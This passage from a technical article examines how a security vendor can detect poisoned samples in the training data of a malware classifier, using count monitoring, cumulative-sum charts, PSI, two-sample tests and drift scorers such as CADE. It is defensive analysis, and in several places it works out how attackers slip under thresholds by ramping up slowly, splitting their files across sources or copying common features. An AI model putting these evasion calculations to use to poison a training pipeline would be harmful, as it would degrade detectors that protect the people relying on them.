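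| Silent sensors | Suppression, or a power cut | Repaired machines, or forged check-ins |

Monitoring should count label changes in each direction separately. If 400 files change from malicious to benign on the same day that 400 others change from benign to malicious, the share of malicious labels stays the same.

Cryptographic hashes find exact duplicates but not variants of one program. NSA's guidance recommends fuzzy matching and clustering to find near-duplicates, mainly because repeated data makes a model worse at handling new cases. Near-duplicates can also help a poisoning attack by outweighing the clean samples around them. The guidance also warns about missing metadata. At the invented vendor, a file without an account name would not count toward any cap on files per account.

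Late records distort the other counts. If 5% of Tuesday's records come from offline laptops and arrive between Wednesday and Friday, Tuesday's total will look low on Tuesday night compared with the complete totals from earlier weeks. The vendor should compare it with the totals that earlier Tuesdays had reached by the same hour. A large batch of late records from one source is also worth checking, because it changes the data for a period that analysts may already have reviewed.

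### An expected range

Office computers send less at night and at weekends, so a vendor should compare each count with the same hour or weekday in a baseline window. Suppose the last eight Tuesdays brought, in ascending order, 94, 96, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105 and 152 thousand files, and the highest total came during a malware outbreak. Their mean is about 106 thousand and their standard deviation 19 thousand. The outbreak has made the expected range far too wide, so a new total of 125 thousand is only one standard deviation above the mean.

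The median is more robust. Here it is 100, and the median distance from it is 3.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation for normally distributed data, in this case 5.2, and the new total is then 4.8 standard deviations too high. With μ_t as the expected count for time t, σ_t as its usual deviation and x_t as the actual count, the z-score is

z_t = (x_t − μ_t) / σ_t

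Public holidays need their own expected values, and an attacker who raises the volume slowly can shift the baseline itself.

It is tempting to calculate σ_t from theory. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a fixed average rate, and its standard deviation is the square root of the mean. For 100,000 files a day that would be about 316, but the invented vendor's daily total varies by 5,000. Files don't arrive independently. One campaign sends the same attachment to thousands of people, a customer installs new software on every machine at once, and a server that was down for a day delivers its backlog. If λ is the average count and the underlying rate varies from day to day by a fraction c, the variance is

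λ + c²λ²

With λ at 100,000 and c at 5%, the standard deviation is about 5,010, nearly all of it from the second term. Limits set at three Poisson standard deviations would trigger an alarm on about 85% of ordinary days.

### One thousand extra files

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 files to the vendor's usual 100,000. The total rises by 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. But suppose all the files come from new accounts, which normally send 500 files a day with a standard deviation of 50. Their count rises to 1,500, and

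z = (1,500 − 500) / 50 = 20

Counting only data from new accounts removes the variation from customers and partners but keeps all of an attack that comes from new accounts. An attacker who uses old accounts won't change this count, so the vendor has to monitor many subsets of its data, divided by source, account age, country, file type and label, and by combinations of these.

Every additional slice brings more false alarms. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains that, with normally distributed data and limits at three standard deviations, a false alarm occurs about once in 370 observations. A vendor that checks 10,000 slices once a day would get about 27 false alarms daily, and about 650 if it checked them hourly. To cut false alarms from daily checks to one a week, it would have to raise the limit to about 4.3 standard deviations. An attacker could then add about 215 files a day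 through new accounts without triggering an alarm, compared with 150 under the old limit. In practice, the limit would probably have to be even higher, letting more files through, because telemetry has more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts.

Grouping related alarms saves some work. If a large customer loses its internet connection, volume may drop in hundreds of slices at once, and one analyst can handle the resulting alarms as a single event.

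### Small changes that last

An attacker who stays below the daily limit can still add a lot of files over several weeks. An exponentially weighted moving average reveals such changes by combining each new value with the past. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the usual formula, which for z-scores is

E_t = r × z_t + (1 − r) × E_(t−1), starting from E_0 = 0

A small weight r makes the average depend more on earlier days. If the daily values are independent, the average's standard deviation settles at √(r / (2 − r)) times that of the daily values, which is one third when r is 0.2. With that weight, if the daily count rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the average moves towards a value three of its own standard deviations above normal.

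The cumulative sum adds up the excesses directly. In his lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) presents it in a form equivalent to

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − k), starting from C_0 = 0

The vendor investigates when the sum C_t exceeds a limit h. Subtracting the allowance k brings the sum back towards zero on ordinary days, and the sum never goes below zero, so a quiet month can't offset a later rise. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a run of days at z = 1.5 raises the sum from zero by 1 each day and triggers an alarm on the sixth day, even though every day is well below a single-day limit of z = 3.

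Bourazas also gives an approximation for the average time to an alarm. If the count has shifted by δ standard deviations, let a = k − δ and b = h + 1.166. The average time is then about

(e^(2ab) − 2ab − 1) / (2a²)

or b² when a is zero. Setting δ to zero gives the average interval between false alarms. The following table applies the formula to daily counts with h = 5.

| k | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise of 0.5 | Days to detect a rise of 1 |
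|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 142 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 938 | 38 | 10 |
| 1.0 | about 113,000 | 938 | 38 |

A small k detects small lasting shifts quickly but gives more false alarms, while a large k gives almost none but leaves a modest shift undetected for months. If the vendor adjusts h to keep the false-alarm rate constant, k = δ/2 detects a shift of size δ fastest. By comparison, a plain upper limit of three standard deviations would take about 44 days on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation.

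Suppose the sharing service's daily file count averages 30,000 with a standard deviation of 1,500, and an attacker adds 750 files a day, enough to control 1% of the vendor's labelled data. This shifts the count by 0.5 standard deviations. With k = 0.25, the alarm comes after about 17 days and 12,750 poisoned files, probably before the next monthly release. With k = 0.5, it comes after about 38 days, when the release has probably already gone out. The 11 files a day of a targeted attack would shift the count by 0.007 standard deviations, which is too little to detect with any choice of k.

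An alarm also gives a rough date for when the change began. Bourazas estimates this as the day after the sum was last zero. The vendor can use its lineage records to hold back files that arrived from that day on.

These figures apply when each day's count doesn't depend on the previous day's. In Bourazas's example, false alarms normally come 200 observations apart, but the gap shrinks to 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next observation. Malware campaigns last for days, so deviations in telemetry counts probably carry over too. The usual remedy is to predict each day's count from the preceding days and chart the prediction errors.

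Very small counts need another adjustment, because their distribution is lopsided. For Poisson counts, the vendor can add up raw counts in place of z-scores and set

k = (λ_1 − λ_0) / (ln λ_1 − ln λ_0)

where λ_0 is the normal rate and λ_1 the rate worth detecting. For a machine that normally sends four files a day, with eight as the rate worth detecting, k is about 5.8, so only days with six or more files push the sum up.

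### Shares of sources and labels

The population stability index (PSI) puts a whole set of shares into one number. Banks commonly use it to check whether their customers still resemble the people on whom they built a credit model. If b_i is the share of category i in the baseline window and a_i its share today, then

PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) × ln(a_i / b_i)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when the shares being compared are identical. In *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, Yurdakul and Naranjo describe the usual rule of thumb, under which values below 0.10 mean little change, values up to 0.25 mean moderate change, and anything higher is a reason to act. They point out that people use these cut-offs without reference to error rates. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* puts severe change at 0.2 and suggests adjusting the thresholds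 to match their effect on the model's performance. These conventional cut-offs are poorly suited to a large security vendor.

If the invented vendor's sharing service sends 31,000 files instead of 30,000 and the other sources stay the same, the PSI of the five source shares is 0.0002. Reaching 0.10 would take about 28,000 extra files, which would almost double the service's normal flow. The PSI of the label shares is similarly slow to rise. An increase in malicious labels from 50% to 55% would change the labels of 3,750 of the 75,000 files labelled each day, yet the PSI would be only 0.01. It is better to calculate the PSI for every day in the baseline window and set the alarm near the highest values seen on ordinary days.

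A new contributor has a baseline share of zero, which makes the logarithm undefined. Fiddler AI's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)* suggests adding 0.01 to every share or one to every count. The choice can decide the result of the check. If a new source supplies 1,000 files on top of the usual 100,000, and the baseline contains 3 million files, adding 0.01 to every share gives a PSI of about 0.007, while adding one to every count gives about 0.10. Counting new sources separately is safer.

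PSI also ignores total volume. If every source loses half its files, the shares stay the same and the index is zero.

Label shares often change for harmless reasons. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that the share of malware in the EMBER data fluctuates between batches, and that the data has a break between the 2017 and 2018 releases. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, lists other measures of label change, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence. PSI is the sum of this divergence computed in both directions. The review also notes that a change in a distribution doesn't always affect a model's performance.

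Labels arrive late, so the vendor should also watch the share of files that its current model flags. In a 14-month test on malware data, Canale set a model's threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. The actual rate reached 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, while a standard measure of how well the model ranks files barely changed. During the test, the monthly share of malware from families not in the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. A rising alert rate is an early sign that something has changed, but natural drift can cause it as easily as an attack can.

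### Records that never arrive

A drop in volume can be as harmful as a rise, since a model may fail to learn about malware whose records never reach the training set. The cumulative sum for falling counts reverses the sign of z:

D_t = max(0, D_(t−1) − z_t − k)

Missing data can also be easier to detect in a count of silent machines than in the daily total. If an attacker silences 100 of the invented vendor's 10,000 machines, the vendor loses about 400 files a day, or 0.08 standard deviations of its daily total. But if 300 machines are normally silent each day, with a standard deviation of 20, the number of silent machines rises by five standard deviations. To count them, the vendor needs a list of the machines that should report, because a program that only analyses incoming records may have nothing to analyse when a source stops. OpenSearch, an open-source search and monitoring project,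 improved its anomaly detector after finding that the detector handled missing data poorly in cases such as the payment company Klarna's.

The disappearance of a malware family is hard to notice when its daily count is already small, because the count can't fall below zero. If a family normally produces three independent files a day, it will produce none on about 5% of days by chance alone. Across 10,000 such families, an alarm for every empty day would mean about 500 false alarms a day. Three empty days in a row have a probability of about 0.012%, so waiting for them would cut the false alarms to about one a day, which makes the alarm usable but delays it by three days.

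Evidence from the affected machine can shorten the delay. MITRE's *Detection of Defense Impairment through Disabled or Modified Tools across OS Platforms* (2025) recommends looking for an unusual absence of telemetry together with signs that someone has stopped a security service or changed its settings. On Linux, for instance, the logs may stop abruptly after someone runs commands with administrator rights. The guidance is meant for catching intruders, but a vendor can use the same signals to mark a gap in its training data as suspicious. It also allows for lists of administrators permitted to stop services, since ordinary maintenance looks much the same.

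An attacker may also leave the sensor running and suppress only the records of one program. The machine still checks in, and the total volume of data it sends hardly changes. To detect this, the vendor can compare different types of record from the same machine, such as program starts and network connections, or check them against the logs of an independent firewall.

Deletion after arrival is easier to detect, because the vendor can account for every file:

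received = accepted + rejected + waiting + deleted for a recorded reason

If the vendor received 100,000 files but can account for only 99,700, it has lost 300, however much daily volume normally varies. This check can detect the loss of a single file, as long as the intruder can't also alter the intake log.

### Validation systems in production

Large technology companies automate many of these checks. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Google engineers Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues described their system and argued that companies should treat data as a production asset as important as their algorithms and infrastructure, because errors in the input can cancel out any gains in accuracy. The open-source version, TensorFlow Data Validation, summarises each batch and compares it with a schema, a description of the fields and values the batch should contain. It catches missing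 features, out-of-range values and wrong data types, according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms. An engineer then corrects the data or, if the change was legitimate, updates the schema.

The tool is still available, and its installation page on TensorFlow's site says that Google continuously tests the recommended build. But the build instructions reproduced on the package index Socket cover only Python 3.9 to 3.11. Python 3.11 came out in 2022, so development may have slowed.

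Writing rules by hand for thousands of data feeds takes a lot of work. Amazon's Deequ can suggest rules from a profile of the data and set thresholds from past quality measurements, as *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes. *Auto-Validate by-History* (Tu, 2023) presents a system that chooses its checks from the statistics of earlier runs and limits false alarms with mathematical guarantees. The system was evaluated on 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft. Such guarantees offer little protection if an attacker's files are already in the history. These tools also mainly detect accidental errors, so a spoofed app with valid fields and a plausible size would pass.

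A failure at Cloudflare in November 2025 shows how useful even simple counts can be (Cloudflare, 2025). The company uses a machine learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its input features, which the company regenerates every five minutes. After a change to database permissions, the query that builds this file began to return duplicate rows. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers on that version who blocked bots turned away many legitimate visitors.

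Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. The company's status page also happened to go down at the same time. It took about three hours from the first errors to restore most traffic.

A check for repeated feature names before release would have caught the faulty file, although it wasn't training data. The software did check the file's size, but when the file was too large, it crashed instead of continuing with the previous version. Engineers fixed the problem by distributing an older, valid file. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as those it receives from users.

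## Testing whether the distribution of features has changed

If an attacker gets 300 files into a source on a day when legitimate uploads fall by 300, the file count stays the same, but the contents of the files change. The pipeline records those contents as features, and a two-sample test can compare the features of two sets of files. A security vendor usually compares the files from a baseline window with the files that arrived today.

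### How a two-sample test works

Let P be the distribution behind the baseline files and Q the distribution behind today's files. The null hypothesis is that P = Q. The vendor calculates a statistic that tends to be larger the more the two samples differ. The vendor then calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if P = Q. If the p-value is below a significance level α chosen in advance, often 0.05, the vendor rejects the null hypothesis.

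Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that a two-sample test can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm by rejecting a true null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α, or it can miss a real difference. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. A high p-value doesn't show that today's data is clean, because a test with little power usually gives a high p-value for poisoned data too.

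If the honest files haven't changed and the attacker controls a share ε of today's files, then

Q = (1 − ε)P + εA

where A is the distribution of the poisoned files. The difference between P and Q is therefore ε times the difference between P and A. Even very strange files make little difference to Q if ε is small.

### Three kinds of test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test handles one numerical feature at a time. Let F_P(z) be the share of baseline files with a value of z or less, and F_Q(z) the same share for today's files. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

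Z = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

If 62% of baseline files and 55% of today's are smaller than one megabyte, and the gap is narrower at every other size, then Z = 0.07. The test can detect a change in the spread or shape of a distribution as well as in its average. But poisoned files can't widen the true gap by more than their share of the data, ε. With 100,000 files in each sample, Z must exceed about 1.36 × √(2 / 100,000) = 0.006 for the test to reject at α = 0.05, so 300 poisoned files, or 0.3%, will usually pass.

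The KS test also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose 10% of files are packed and 50% have a digital signature, both before and after an attack, but the share with both rises from 1% to 5%. Neither feature's own distribution has changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two files are. A common choice is e^(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical feature lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard estimate for n baseline files x and m new files y:

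MMD² = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(x_i, x_j) + [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(y_i, y_j) − [2 / (nm)] Σ_(i,j) k(x_i, y_j)

MMD² is the average similarity within the old sample, plus the average similarity within the new one, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If these averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.39, MMD² is 0.04. If the two distributions are identical, it is zero on average. To get a p-value, the vendor pools the files, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one.

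MMD can detect changes in how features are combined, but only if the kernel gives enough weight to the features involved. With hundreds of irrelevant features, the distances between files are mostly noise. Because MMD² is a squared distance, poisoning 1% of a sample produces only a ten-thousandth of the value that poisoning all of it would. Testing 100,000 files against 100,000 others requires comparing about 20 billion pairs, before any random splits. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power.

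In a classifier test, the vendor labels the baseline files "old" and today's files "new", shuffles them, and trains a model on one part to tell old from new. It then measures the model's accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the model can only guess, and its accuracy on n test files varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1 / (2√n). Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the power. If a real difference raises the expected accuracy to 50% plus δ, the probability of detecting it is about

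Φ( (δ√n − z_α / 2) / √(1/4 − δ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05.

Suppose every poisoned file carries a mark that no clean file has, and the model learns to detect it perfectly. If the model labels marked files as new and all others as old, it classifies every old file correctly but only the poisoned share ε of the new ones, so its accuracy exceeds chance by δ = ε / 2. With 100,000 old and 100,000 new files, half of them held out for the test, the formula gives these results.

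| Poisoned files among 100,000 new ones | Accuracy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.5% | 94% |
| 300 | 50.15% | 24% |
| 15 | 50.0075% | 5.5% |

The last figure is barely above the 5% false alarm rate. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes the low power of classifier tests to using part of the sample for training and to measuring accuracy, which scores each answer only as right or wrong.

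Analysts can also rank the test files by how confident the model is that each one is new, then examine the top of the list. None of the other tests provides such a ranking. If 1,000 files were poisoned, about 500 would be in the test half and would appear at the top. All of them would be new, which could hardly happen by chance. If only 15 were poisoned, seven or eight would be in the test half, and the model would have to learn the mark from the other seven or eight. Seven files picked at random are all new with probability 1/128, so a daily check would produce the same result by chance about every four months.

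### What an earlier benchmark found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests in *Failing Loudly*, using two collections of small images. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the new images by adding noise, rotating them or removing one class, among other changes. They then tested between 10 and 10,000 images at α = 0.05, and tried several ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing.

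The best method Rabanser and colleagues tested ran a KS test on the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to each class, then combined the results. With 1,000 new images, it detected 70% of the shifts, compared with 61% for the best version of MMD and 51% for the classifier test. A malware vendor could apply the method with little extra computation, since its current model already scores every incoming file. But poisoned files that get the same scores as ordinary harmless files would leave the distribution of scores unchanged.

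Shifts that affected few images were hard to detect. When only 10% of the images were altered, the best method detected 54% of shifts using 1,000 images and 66% using 10,000. The invented vendor's attacker sends 300 of 100,000 files, or 0.3%, a share more than 30 times smaller than 10%.

One of the shifts was deliberate manipulation, in which the researchers changed pixels so that an image classifier would make mistakes. The best method detected it 83% of the time with 1,000 images, against 40% for MMD. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because the researchers designed the changes to fool the classifier and didn't try to evade the shift test. Rabanser and colleagues say their approach isn't a defence against worst-case attacks. When images are reduced to a few numbers, many different images give the same result, so an attacker can look for changes that don't affect those numbers.

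The benchmark also found an unplanned difference in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that comes already divided into training and test images. The tests rejected the assumption that the two sets are alike, largely because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the shift did not harm the classifier. A vendor with 100,000 files a day will constantly find such differences, so, as with the PSI, it should set its alarm threshold from the values the test gives on ordinary days.

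### Fifteen files among 100,000

A simpler calculation shows how small an attack a test of single features can detect. Suppose a feature normally occurs in a share p of files, and m of today's n files are poisoned and all carry it. They raise the expected count by m(1 − p), since some of the honest files in their place would have had the feature anyway. If files are independent, the shift in standard deviations is

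m(1 − p) / √(np(1 − p))

If a feature occurs in 10% of files, the number of files with that feature in a set of 100,000 has a standard deviation of about 95. A thousand poisoned files raise the count by 900, or 9.5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Fifteen poisoned files, the same fraction that was enough to change the verdict on TikTok in the AndroVenom experiments, raise it by 0.14 standard deviations.

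An increase is easier to detect in a rarer feature. If a feature normally occurs in 10 of the 100,000 files, 15 more is an increase of 15 / √10 = 4.7 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, an increase at least that large would happen by chance about once in a million days. But small counts follow a Poisson distribution, which has a longer upper tail, and the exact probability of 25 or more files is 0.000047, over 40 times higher.

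The vendor also has to test every feature, because it doesn't know which one the attacker used. Testing each of EMBER2024's 2,568 features at α = 0.05 would give about 128 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the features depend on one another. The threshold becomes 0.05 / 2,568 = 0.000019, and a count of 25 no longer triggers an alarm.

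The test only just misses the attack, since 26 files would trigger the alarm. The number of honest files also varies, and on about 42% of days there would be 11 or more, so the attack would be detected. The next table shows how many files with the feature it takes to trigger the alarm when the vendor expects ten.

| What the vendor scans | Threshold for the p-value | Files needed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature on one day | 0.05 | 16 |
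| 2,568 features on one day | 0.000019 | 26 |
| 2,568 features on each of 30 days | 0.00000065 | 30 |
| All 3.3 million pairs of features on one day | 0.000000015 | 33 |

Correcting for many tests thus raises the number of files needed to trigger an alarm by less than one might expect. Using common features helps a small targeted attack far more. An attacker who copies a popular app gives his files features that thousands of legitimate files also have, and scanning single features won't find them. A rare combination of common features could still reveal the attack. If a pair of features normally appears together once in 100 days, four files with that pair on one day would in theory trigger an alarm even in a scan of all pairs. But new software brings unfamiliar combinations every day, usually in more than one file, so it could trigger the same alarm.

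### When files arrive in groups

Lopez-Paz and Oquab define a sample as a set of independent examples, and the Poisson calculation also assumes independence. Files from the same malware campaign or software update are not independent. Suppose the files with the rare feature come from an average of two campaigns a day, each producing five files. The daily average is still ten files, but 25 or more arrive on any day with at least five campaigns, which is about 5% of days. The p-value of 0.000047 would then be too small by a factor of more than 1,000.

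One remedy is to count campaigns instead of files by treating all near-duplicates as one item. In a permutation test, the vendor can move whole campaigns or uploaders between the samples, so that the random splits preserve the grouping. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes some attacks harder to detect. Fifteen slightly different copies of one app become a single item, which no test of distributions will detect. The vendor therefore also needs to record the size of each group and compare it with the sizes of ordinary groups from the same source.

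Dependence between days is a problem here, as it is on volume charts. Rabanser and colleagues left correlated data streams to future work.

### The baseline window and repeated tests

If the vendor compares each day only with the day before, an attacker can avoid detection by increasing the number of poisoned files slowly. Suppose he starts with 10 poisoned files a day and adds 10 more each day, all with the feature that normally occurs in 10% of files. The daily count of files with that feature then rises by only 9 a day, which is too little to detect when the standard deviation is 95. By day 100 he is sending 1,000 poisoned files a day. The count is then 9.5 standard deviations above a fixed baseline from before the attack, but only about 1.5 above the average of the last 30 days, because that average already includes many poisoned files.

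A fixed baseline has the opposite fault. Malware changes, so after a few months almost every test against the baseline will find a shift in the distribution, whether or not an attacker has tampered with the data.

Three studies from 2026 tested drift measures on security data, and two of them have results relevant to this choice. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, published in August, used the previous batch as its baseline. The study took 23,190 Android malware files from five families, sorted each family's files by date and split them into batches of 50. A classifier had to tell the families apart. The researchers compared MMD with two other retraining triggers. One was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of a batch and then checks whether the share of files outside it changes. The other divided neighbouring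 batches into clusters and measured how well separated the clusters were. The results below are for a neural network, at a typical setting of each trigger.

| When the model is retrained | Accuracy | Retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When MMD reports a change | 93.8% | 69% |
| When the one-class model reports a change | 94.9% | 65% |
| When the clusters change | 94.8% | 58% |

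All three triggers preserved most of the benefit of retraining. But the study did not compare them with retraining at every third batch, which would save about as much work, so it is hard to say how much detection itself contributed. Because they had too little data, the researchers also tuned the classifiers on the test files, and they describe the resulting accuracies as an upper bound.

The frequency of the alarms matters more to a defender worried about poisoning. Averaged over all the thresholds tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, MMD reported a change at roughly a third of the batches, while chance alone would account for at most a tenth. Nobody had poisoned the data, so ordinary evolution from one batch to the next was enough to trigger the test. A vendor that held back every batch with a low p-value would reject a large share of unpoisoned malware.

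Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured change against both kinds of baseline in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, a September study of network traffic recorded in July and August 2016. For each feature they sorted the values into bins around the median and added up the changes in the bins' shares:

S = Σ |share of bin k now − share of bin k before|

They calculated this distance both between successive periods and from the first period, and scored the feature by the comparison that showed less stability. A slow drift in one direction therefore counts against a feature even if each step is small.

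The purpose was to choose stable features for an attack detector, not to raise alarms. A model trained on the first two days with the selected features kept an average of 60% of its initial performance over the later periods. A model with the basic traffic features kept 38%, and one with a larger set that included measures of the network's structure kept 52%. Performance was very poor in some periods. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the model with the selected features scored only 0.07 in its worst period, compared with 0.03 for the model with the basic ones.

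The study did not test poisoning, and Michel and colleagues acknowledge that a feature's distribution can stay the same while its relation to the labels changes. Label spoofing can cause this kind of change, which leaves almost nothing for a test on features alone to detect.

Attackers can backdate files, so the vendor should sort them by arrival time, whatever baseline it uses. The April study (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) used the dates written inside the files, which the files' makers control, and had to discard about 10% of its samples because those dates conflicted with when the samples first appeared on VirusTotal.

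Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing changes, 30 independent daily tests at α = 0.05 have a 79% chance of producing at least one. The same problem arises if the vendor adds each day's files to one growing sample and retests it every evening, because each test is another opportunity to reject. To limit this, the vendor can set the number of false alarms it will accept in a month and divide that number among the planned tests. The table's third row does this for 30 days, which raises the number of files needed from 26 to 30.

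### Testing within each class and source

A test on the whole intake also detects changes in the proportion of malware. In the earlier example, the share of packed files rose only because malware made up more of the intake. The vendor can avoid such alarms by testing malware and benign files separately.

Testing each class separately can also reveal changes that the other class would hide. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, the April study, gives some evidence of this. Kalný and colleagues took the six largest malware families in EMBER2024, reduced the 2,568 features to 10, and trained a small decision tree on the data from each two-month window. They then measured how much the tree's rules changed from one window to the next and whether that change predicted a loss of accuracy.

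When the trees separated two malware families, the best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 with the change in accuracy. When they separated a family from harmless files, the strongest average correlation was −0.22. For one measure, the correlation was 0.8 in one family and −0.85 in another, so a single rule for all families would have failed. Kalný and colleagues suggest that the stable features of harmless software mask the changes within a family. This is plausible, but each correlation rests on few windows, and even the correlations behind the 0.42 average varied widely between families. With two-week windows, the best average fell to 0.11, which suggests this method would be too slow to stop a poisoned batch before a monthly release.

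Kalný and colleagues didn't test deliberate manipulation either, but they name it as a next step. They describe a related study by Jurečková and Jureček, who altered malware with an evasion tool so that they knew exactly when it changed. A rule-based detector recognised the change with 92% accuracy across six malware families. The study tested evasive malware, though, and a few poisoned files in a large intake would be much harder to find.

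A vendor can also test whether labels have changed for files with the same features. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) adapts the classifier test for such questions. It gives more weight to kinds of files that have become rarer and less to kinds that have become more common, so that a change in the mix alone leaves the expected accuracy at 50%. This could reveal label spoofing that a feature test misses. However, the weights must be estimated, and estimating them accurately enough requires a large part of the data.

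Dividing the data by source makes small attacks easier to detect, as it did with file counts. The next table applies the earlier formula to the feature that occurs in 10% of files, assuming all the poisoned files come through new accounts on the sharing service, which normally send 500 files a day.

| Files tested | Number | Shift from 300 poisoned files | Shift from 15 poisoned files |
|---|---|---|---|
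| Whole intake | 100,000 | 2.8 standard deviations | 0.14 |
| Sharing service | 30,000 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| New accounts | 500 | 40 | 2.0 |

The attack with 300 files is obvious once the vendor looks at the sharing service alone. The attack with 15 files puts its feature two standard deviations above average among the new accounts, which would be suspicious if the vendor had a reason to watch that one feature. But in a scan of 2,568 features, about 58 would be at least that far above average by chance.

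## Detectors that score single samples for drift, and how they behave under attack

Most tests on whole batches can show that today's files differ from last month's, but not which files an analyst should open, and analysts can open very few. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day. For the invented vendor, that would be 80 of 100,000 files.

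Malware teams therefore give each file a drift score and send the most unusual ones to analysts, who label them for the next training set. This is active learning, which Saul and colleagues describe as the predominant way of countering drift in malware detection. The drift scores thus determine which new files the model learns from. An attacker may want his poisoned files to look unusual so that an analyst adds them to the training data, but he later wants his malware to look ordinary so that no analyst examines it.

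A classifier's own uncertainty about a file is the simplest drift score, but it can miss files from unknown malware families. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the classes in its training data, so it may assign such a file a high probability of belonging to one of them. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how far a file lies from every known class.

### CADE: distance from the centre of a class

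CADE uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a file's features into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and the decoder tries to rebuild the features from it. For one set of Android malware, Yang, Guo and colleagues compressed 1,340 features into seven numbers. CADE's autoencoder is contrastive, meaning that training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Training minimises

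average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average of [ (1 − y_ij) d_ij² + y_ij max(0, m − d_ij)² ]

Here x is a file's features, x̂ is the rebuilt version, d_ij is the distance between the embeddings of files i and j, and y_ij is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. With m = 10, the value used in the paper, two files of the same class that lie 2 apart add 4 to the second average. Two files of different classes add (10 − 7)² = 9 if they lie 7 apart and nothing if they lie 10 or more apart.

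After training, CADE scores a new file in five steps.

1. Encode all the training files and average the embeddings of each class. This average is the class centroid.
2. Measure the distance from each training file to its class centroid, and take the median distance, d̃, for each class.
3. Calculate each class's usual spread, MAD = 1.4826 × the median of |d − d̃|.
4. Encode the new file, measure its distance d to each centroid, and calculate an anomaly score for each class, A = |d − d̃| / MAD.
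5. Take the smallest of these scores. If it is above 3.5, the file is unusual for every class and counts as drifting.

Suppose five harmless training files lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 from their centroid. The median distance is 1.0, the median deviation from it is 0.2, and the MAD is about 0.30. A new file at a distance of 2.5 scores 1.5 / 0.30, or about 5, for the harmless class. If it scores 8 for the malicious class, its final score is the lower of the two, 5, and CADE flags it. A file at a distance of 1.5 would score about 1.7 and pass.

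Because the formula uses the absolute difference from the median, even a file lying exactly on the harmless centroid scores about 3.4, nearly high enough to be flagged. This matters little in practice, since CADE ranks flagged files by their distance to the nearest centroid, and such a file would be at the bottom of the analysts' list.

Yang, Guo and colleagues tested CADE by leaving each of eight Android malware families out of training in turn and checking whether CADE flagged its files as drifting. CADE's F1 score averaged 0.96 across the eight families, compared with 0.80 for the older system Transcend. On Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon, CADE scored 0.95 when trained on 10 families and tested with 160 new ones. The score fell to 0.87 when CADE was trained on 15 families, mainly because some new variants of those families lay further from the training data than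 the new families did.

In another experiment, a classifier trained on one Android collection, Drebin, had an F1 score of only 0.70 on a slightly newer one, Marvin. Adding 150 Marvin files chosen by CADE to the training data raised the score to 0.92, while 150 chosen by Transcend raised it only to 0.76. These figures may overstate CADE's advantage. Barbero and colleagues argue that pairing these two collections makes drift unusually easy to detect, and that the CADE paper used Transcend with an arbitrary measure of similarity and without its thresholds. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that CADE's autoencoder can miss changes in the patterns the classifier depends on, because the two are separate.

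### Transcend and Transcendent: fit with the predicted class

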